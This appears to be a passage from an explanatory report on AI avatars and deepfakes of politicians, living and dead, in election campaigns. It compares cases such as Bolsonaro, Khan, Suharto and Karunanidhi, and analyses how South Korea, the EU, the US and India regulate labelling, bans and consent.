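Yoon Suk-yeol, who narrowly won South Korea's presidential election in March 2022, used an avatar during the campaign to reach more voters, particularly younger ones online. He was free to campaign in person, and his team presented the avatar as "AI Yoon". Staff wrote its answers to voters' questions, often with jokes that the real Yoon, a former prosecutor with a stiff public manner, would have been unlikely to make. The election authorities allowed the avatar as long as the campaign labelled it.

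A later video of Yoon is more relevant to the Bolsonaro case. Before the local elections that June, people shared a clip of an AI Yoon appearing to support his party's candidate for head of Namhae county. Yoon was president by then, and South Korean presidents must stay neutral in elections. The opposition asked whether he had approved the clip, since doing so could have been a serious breach of his duties. Moraes asked Bolsonaro's lawyers much the same question four years later.

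Donald Trump's AI voice mainly saved him from having to make a recording. The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Sends Out AI Version of Himself to Campaign* (2026) reported on 8 September 2026 that he had shared a one-minute advertisement for Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored mortgage company, narrated partly by a clone of his voice. The word "campaign" in the headline overstates this, because the advertisement promoted the company and Trump's economic record but did not endorse a candidate in November's midterm elections. The US housing director, Bill Pulte, had already posted it in January. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *An AI-generated version of Trump's voice is used in ad*, reported at the time that the Trump administration had given permission for the clone.

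The version of the advertisement on Trump's X account had a small notice at the bottom saying that the audio was AI-generated and used with permission. The Daily Beast reported that the notice was missing from the version he posted on Truth Social.

### Leaders who had died

Parties in Indonesia and India have used AI likenesses of dead leaders to remind voters of those leaders' legacy. In January 2024, a month before Indonesia's general election, a deputy chair of the Golkar party posted a three-minute video of Suharto, the authoritarian president who ruled the country for three decades and died in 2008. In it, Suharto introduces himself as Indonesia's second president and asks people to vote for the candidates of Golkar, which had been his own political machine. The video had millions of views on X alone, and Golkar did not hide that it was AI-made.

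The same month, an AI likeness of M. Karunanidhi appeared on a screen at a book launch in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Karunanidhi led the state government five times and died in 2018. The likeness gave a speech congratulating the author, an old political ally, and praising the leadership of Karunanidhi's son, M. K. Stalin, who by then ran both his father's party and the state government. The audience knew Karunanidhi was dead, and the organisers were open about using AI.

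The Karunanidhi video is the nearest parallel to the family side of the Bolsonaro video, since both showed a synthetic father praising his son to a friendly audience. Karunanidhi and Suharto were both dead, so neither could approve the words attributed to him. Their deaths made it easier for viewers to recognise the videos as artificial, but harder to know whether Suharto, for example, would have endorsed Golkar's candidates in 2024. No penalty appears to have followed in either case.

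### How the cases compare

"Legally silenced" here means that an official order restricted the person's political communication. Imprisonment alone does not count.

| Case | Alive? | Legally silenced? | Authorised? | Labelled as AI? | Endorsing whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jair Bolsonaro, 2026 | Yes | Yes, by a ban on political statements | No, according to his lawyers | Yes | His son |
| Khan, 2023–24 | Yes | Yes, by a radio and television ban | Yes, according to his party | Yes | His party's allies |
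| İmamoğlu, 2025–26 | Yes | Partly, by blocks on his accounts | Apparently | Unclear | Himself and his party's leader |
| Lula, 2018 | Yes | Partly, by a refusal to let him record | Yes | No AI used | Haddad |
| Yoon's official avatar, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Himself |
| Trump, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | On X only | Fannie Mae and his own record |
| Suharto, 2024 | No | No | Not by him | Disclosed by the party | Golkar's candidates |
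| Karunanidhi, 2024 | No | No | Not by him | Openly presented as AI | His son |

In Brazil, the PL showed a labelled AI likeness of a living politician endorsing another person. A court had forbidden him to make political statements, and his own lawyers denied that he had authorised the endorsement. No other case in the table combines all these features. Khan's case matches on most points, but his party said that he had supplied the words.

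The difference therefore depends heavily on the lawyers' denial. If Bolsonaro approved the video, his case is much more like Khan's, though with a stricter ban and a single named successor. The combination may also have occurred before without attracting attention abroad. The Namhae clip came close in 2022, but it involved a president's duty of neutrality rather than a court order against a prisoner, and it concerned one county in a local election.

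## Would the same video be legal in other countries?

The PL's convention video would probably be legal in the European Union and most of the United States. In South Korea, it would probably be illegal once the party streamed it to the public. India is harder to predict because its rules depend partly on whether the video misled voters about a man who had not agreed to it. These answers assume that a party there did what the PL did, which was to show a realistic, labelled likeness of a living politician, apparently without his permission, 71 days before the vote.

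| Legal system | Main rule in late 2026 | Is a label enough? | Does consent matter? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Ban on realistic AI campaign content for 90 days before an election | No | No | Illegal online, arguable in the hall |
| European Union | Duty to disclose deepfakes | Yes | Not under the AI Act | Legal |
| United States | No federal rule, and varying state laws | In most states | In Minnesota, yes | Legal in most states |
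| India | Duty to label, with limits on misleading likenesses | Perhaps not | Yes, if the video is likely to mislead | Uncertain |

### South Korea

South Korea has the strictest of the four laws. Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act, which lawmakers added in December 2023, bans producing, editing, distributing, screening or posting realistic AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won (about US$7,000 to $34,000). *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), from the free-speech group Open Net Korea, notes that the ban applies even if the content is true, labelled or authorised. Before the 90 days begin, campaigns may use such content if they label it.

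The TSE did not decide whether a labelled video can still count as realistic. In South Korea it can, according to the National Election Commission's casebook for the 2026 local elections, *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026). When the commission judges realism, it ignores any label and anything a viewer could work out through careful inspection or background knowledge. The avatar's statement that it was not Bolsonaro would therefore not have helped the PL. South Korea's ban does not cover plain text, so the party could have printed the same speech in a leaflet even if AI had written it.

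The PL's best defence would be the one that worked in Brazil. The South Korean ban doesn't cover ordinary party activity that isn't campaigning. It also allows some ways of campaigning for a party's nomination, including at party-organised speech meetings. A message to delegates in the hall might qualify. The livestream would be harder to defend, because South Korea's Supreme Court uses the voter's point of view to decide what counts as campaigning. A voter who watched Jair Bolsonaro's likeness present his son as the country's future would probably see an attempt to get Flávio elected.

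A South Korean parliamentary committee at first leaned towards allowing labelled AI content, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). Its members discussed how AI could make campaigns cheaper. The committee changed its position after one member, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that fake videos were hard to define and easy to abuse.

The authorities mostly enforce the rules by asking platforms to delete posts. By 20 May 2026, the commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 posts connected with the June local elections, but had made only two criminal complaints and issued 32 warnings. The first complaint under the deepfake provisions concerned a would-be candidate in Ulsan who made it look as if *Time* magazine had put him on its cover. Lee Bo-ram (2026) reported in *딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결* on 3 December that a court had fined him 2 million won. He was convicted of spreading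 false information, so it is hard to tell from his case how a court would treat a labelled endorsement under the 90-day ban.

The ban may not last in its present form. A bill from January 2026 would allow AI in campaigns and ban only deceptive deepfakes, according to Kim Jeong-hwan (2026) in *AI 활용 선거운동은 허용하되, 허위 딥페이크는 금지*, but it does not appear to have passed. Open Net Korea challenged the ban in October 2025 in the Constitutional Court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. On 26 November 2026, the court struck down an older ban on distributing election-related documents in the 180 days before a vote, according to Jang Hye-jin (2026) in *‘과잉금지 원칙’ 꺼내든 헌재*. That decision does not affect deepfakes, but the judges relied on the principle against excessive restrictions, which Open Net Korea also invokes.

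### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates deepfakes mainly through Article 50, which requires an organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. If the work is obviously satirical or artistic, the organisation need only give notice in a way that does not spoil it. Article 50 does not require the consent of the person shown.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, eight days after the PL's convention. The EU delayed other parts of the Act through amendments called the Digital Omnibus but kept this date, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Cobalt, another law firm. They gave companies with AI systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Net Influencer, a trade publication, reports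 that there was no grace period for disclosing deepfakes.

Deepfakes made before 2 August do not need a label retroactively, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A European party that showed the video on 25 July would therefore have complied with Article 50 even without a label. If it had made the video in August, the spoken notice and watermarks would probably have been enough.

The Omnibus also introduced a ban on some deepfakes made without consent, which took effect on 2 December, but it is aimed at sexual images. Member states' laws on elections or on a person's image could still be stricter than the AI Act. The Act does little about supporters who trim off the notice and repost the clip, because its disclosure duty applies to whoever used the AI system in a professional capacity.

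### The United States

The United States has no federal rule on AI in political advertisements. In October 2026, Dale Leal reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that researchers had identified more than 200 political ads made with AI in the midterm campaign, with spending of over $100 million.

Many US states have their own laws, which typically apply for 60 to 120 days before an election and cover false depictions of candidates, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Both limits could have helped the PL, because a 60-day law would not have covered a video shown 71 days before the vote, and Jair Bolsonaro was not a candidate. Louisiana's new disclosure law, *House Bill No. 459* (2026), also concerns the image or likeness of a candidate, so it might not require a label on his avatar.

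California and Minnesota show how much state laws can differ. California requires political committees to put a disclaimer on advertisements that contain AI-generated content, according to *Don't California My Arizona*, a commentary by the law firm Holtzman Vogel. The PL would have had to label the video with the state's required wording, "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", but would not have needed Bolsonaro's permission.

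California also tried to ban "materially deceptive" AI content about elections with AB 2839, which let almost anyone who received such content sue the person who distributed it. Political humorists challenged the law, and Judge John Mendez struck it down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He found that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). His main objection, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), was that the law also covered deepfakes protected by the constitution. Earlier that month, he had struck down AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

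Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in certain periods before party conventions and elections, if the person shown has not consented and the aim is to harm a candidate or influence the result. The law has no exception for labelled content. If Bolsonaro's lawyers told the truth, he did not consent to the PL's video, and it was clearly meant to help Flávio. The party could still argue that the video was shown outside those periods, or that no reasonable person would take a labelled avatar for real speech. WashU Law notes that the law is also being challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

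### India

India's Election Commission regulates AI by issuing directions to political parties under its constitutional power to run elections. A direction of 24 October 2025 applies to every election until further notice, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025). Parties must label AI-altered campaign material with a term such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content".

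The commission also requires the label to cover at least 10% of the visible area and, in a video, to appear at the top of the screen, while audio needs an announcement during the first 10% of its length, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025). For a 46-second speech, that would be roughly the first five seconds. The PL's spoken notice came early enough, but its watermarks may have been too small.

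Consent is a bigger problem. The commission warned parties not to misrepresent anyone's identity, appearance or voice without their consent, as Joy reported in the Deccan Herald. According to AI Spectrum India, the warning applies if the content is likely to mislead voters. The commission could object that the PL's notice let viewers assume Bolsonaro had approved the speech. It could also decide that the video misled nobody about anything important, because Bolsonaro did support his son.

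A label might also make up for the missing consent. Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls*, which describes the same rules for the Tamil Nadu state election, reports that those responsible must make a disclosure if content misrepresents someone without consent. On that reading, the PL's notice might have been enough.

If the commission objected, the party would have three hours to remove the video from its official channels. Indian parties must also keep records of their AI material, including who created it and when. This requirement would have been useful in Brazil, where nobody has publicly identified the avatar's makers.

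### The arguments for labels

The main argument for labels is that they restrict political speech less than a ban does. Open Net Korea regards AI as simply a newer means of expression and argues that existing laws against false statements already cover harmful deepfakes. It also describes uses that a ban would prevent, such as recreating a real event that nobody filmed, or letting voters who fear retaliation use an invented face to campaign.

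Supporters of a ban can reply that it restricts only one way of delivering a message, since Flávio could still have quoted his father or shown old footage of him. That reply is good in his case but weaker for a voter who needs a synthetic face to speak safely. A 90-day ban also covers most of the period when people pay attention to an election.

Labels also let voters hear from a willing endorser who cannot appear in person, as Imran Khan's supporters did. But an ordinary AI label, unlike the caption Khan's party used, does not show whether the endorser was willing.

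The third argument concerns satire. In one of the American advertisements that Dale Leal describes, James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis. His opponent's campaign took remarks Talarico had really made and put them in a scene few people would believe. A ban on realistic AI content could cover this video, while a labelling rule would let it stay online.

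Drawings and obvious cartoons would remain legal under most bans, although they may be less effective than a lifelike parody. Lawmakers can also write an exception for satire, but officials then have to decide what counts as satire. Fortune (2024) reported that a spokesman for California's governor said satire was "alive and well" under the state's laws. The humorists who sued disagreed, and the court sided with them.

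### The arguments for bans

One practical argument for bans is that labels get lost when people share clips. The notice in the Talarico advertisement appears only after 20 seconds, so a clip of the opening has no label. The PL's spoken notice came only at the start, so a clip from later in the video would leave it out.

Lawmakers can require a mark throughout the video and punish people who remove it. In February 2026, a South Korean legislator proposed fines of up to 30 million won for damaging or forging AI labels because existing law had no penalty for this (Park, 2026, *국민의힘 이상휘 의원, AI 생성물 표시 훼손·위변조 금지법 발의*). But such fines are of little use if nobody can find the person who edited the clip.

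Bans have the same problem with anonymous copies. South Korean officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that they struggle to find content in closed group chats. Once they find a copy, a ban makes the decision easier because they don't have to check whether its label is adequate. But they also have to remove harmless posts, and people often ask the commission why it is interfering with content made by fans.

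Another argument for bans is that a realistic video may influence even people who know it is fake, as most of the experiments with warnings suggest. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026), a research paper for the parliament of New South Wales in Australia, describes a study of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election. The study found that 78.3% tried to sway people through humour, emotion or cultural references, not deception. In its classification, even a clearly marked deepfake can help a politician by building a relationship between voters and a fake heroic personality.

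The 78.3% figure describes how the videos were meant to work, not whether they changed anyone's mind. Opponents of bans could also cite it, since it suggests that most of the content a ban would remove is not deceptive. Campaigns have long used music, slogans and flattering pictures to persuade people who know what they are watching. The better reason to treat an avatar differently is that it attributes words to someone who may never have agreed to them.

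In March 2026, New South Wales introduced a ban on publishing deepfakes during election periods. Japan will instead require labels on realistic AI images and video in online election material from March 2027, according to the communications ministry's outline of the new law.

The argument closest to the Brazilian case is that a party can use an avatar to get around a court order, and a label doesn't prevent this. A general ban would penalise the party rather than the prisoner.

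But banning all realistic avatars is a very broad response to a rare situation, and a party could still put the same words in a leaflet. Lawmakers could instead forbid parties from simulating statements by anyone under a court-ordered ban on political communication. This would not affect other campaigns, but it would give judges a new way to limit what a prisoner's allies may say.

### Requiring consent

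A third option is to allow an avatar only if the person shown has consented. This would deal with false endorsements while letting politicians use avatars of themselves. The rule would have to cover only endorsements and similar messages, so that politicians could not use it to block satire.

Even if the person depicted consents, viewers would still need a label to know that the video is synthetic. The law would also have to specify whether general permission is enough or the person must approve each script.

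A consent requirement would in practice be a ban for someone in Jair Bolsonaro's position. Approving the speech could have sent him back to prison, and the video would be unlawful without his approval. The judge who set the terms of his custody would therefore indirectly decide whether his party could use his likeness.

Permission given before the court order would avoid a new breach, but it would not show that Bolsonaro agreed with a speech written months later. Lawmakers could also reverse the rule and let a party use a person's likeness unless that person objects. Bolsonaro could have objected through his lawyers, but his silence would be hard to interpret because an objection would have hurt his son's campaign.

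A less restrictive rule would require the campaign to disclose who wrote the speech and whether the person shown had approved it. The PL could have complied with it without Bolsonaro having to say anything.
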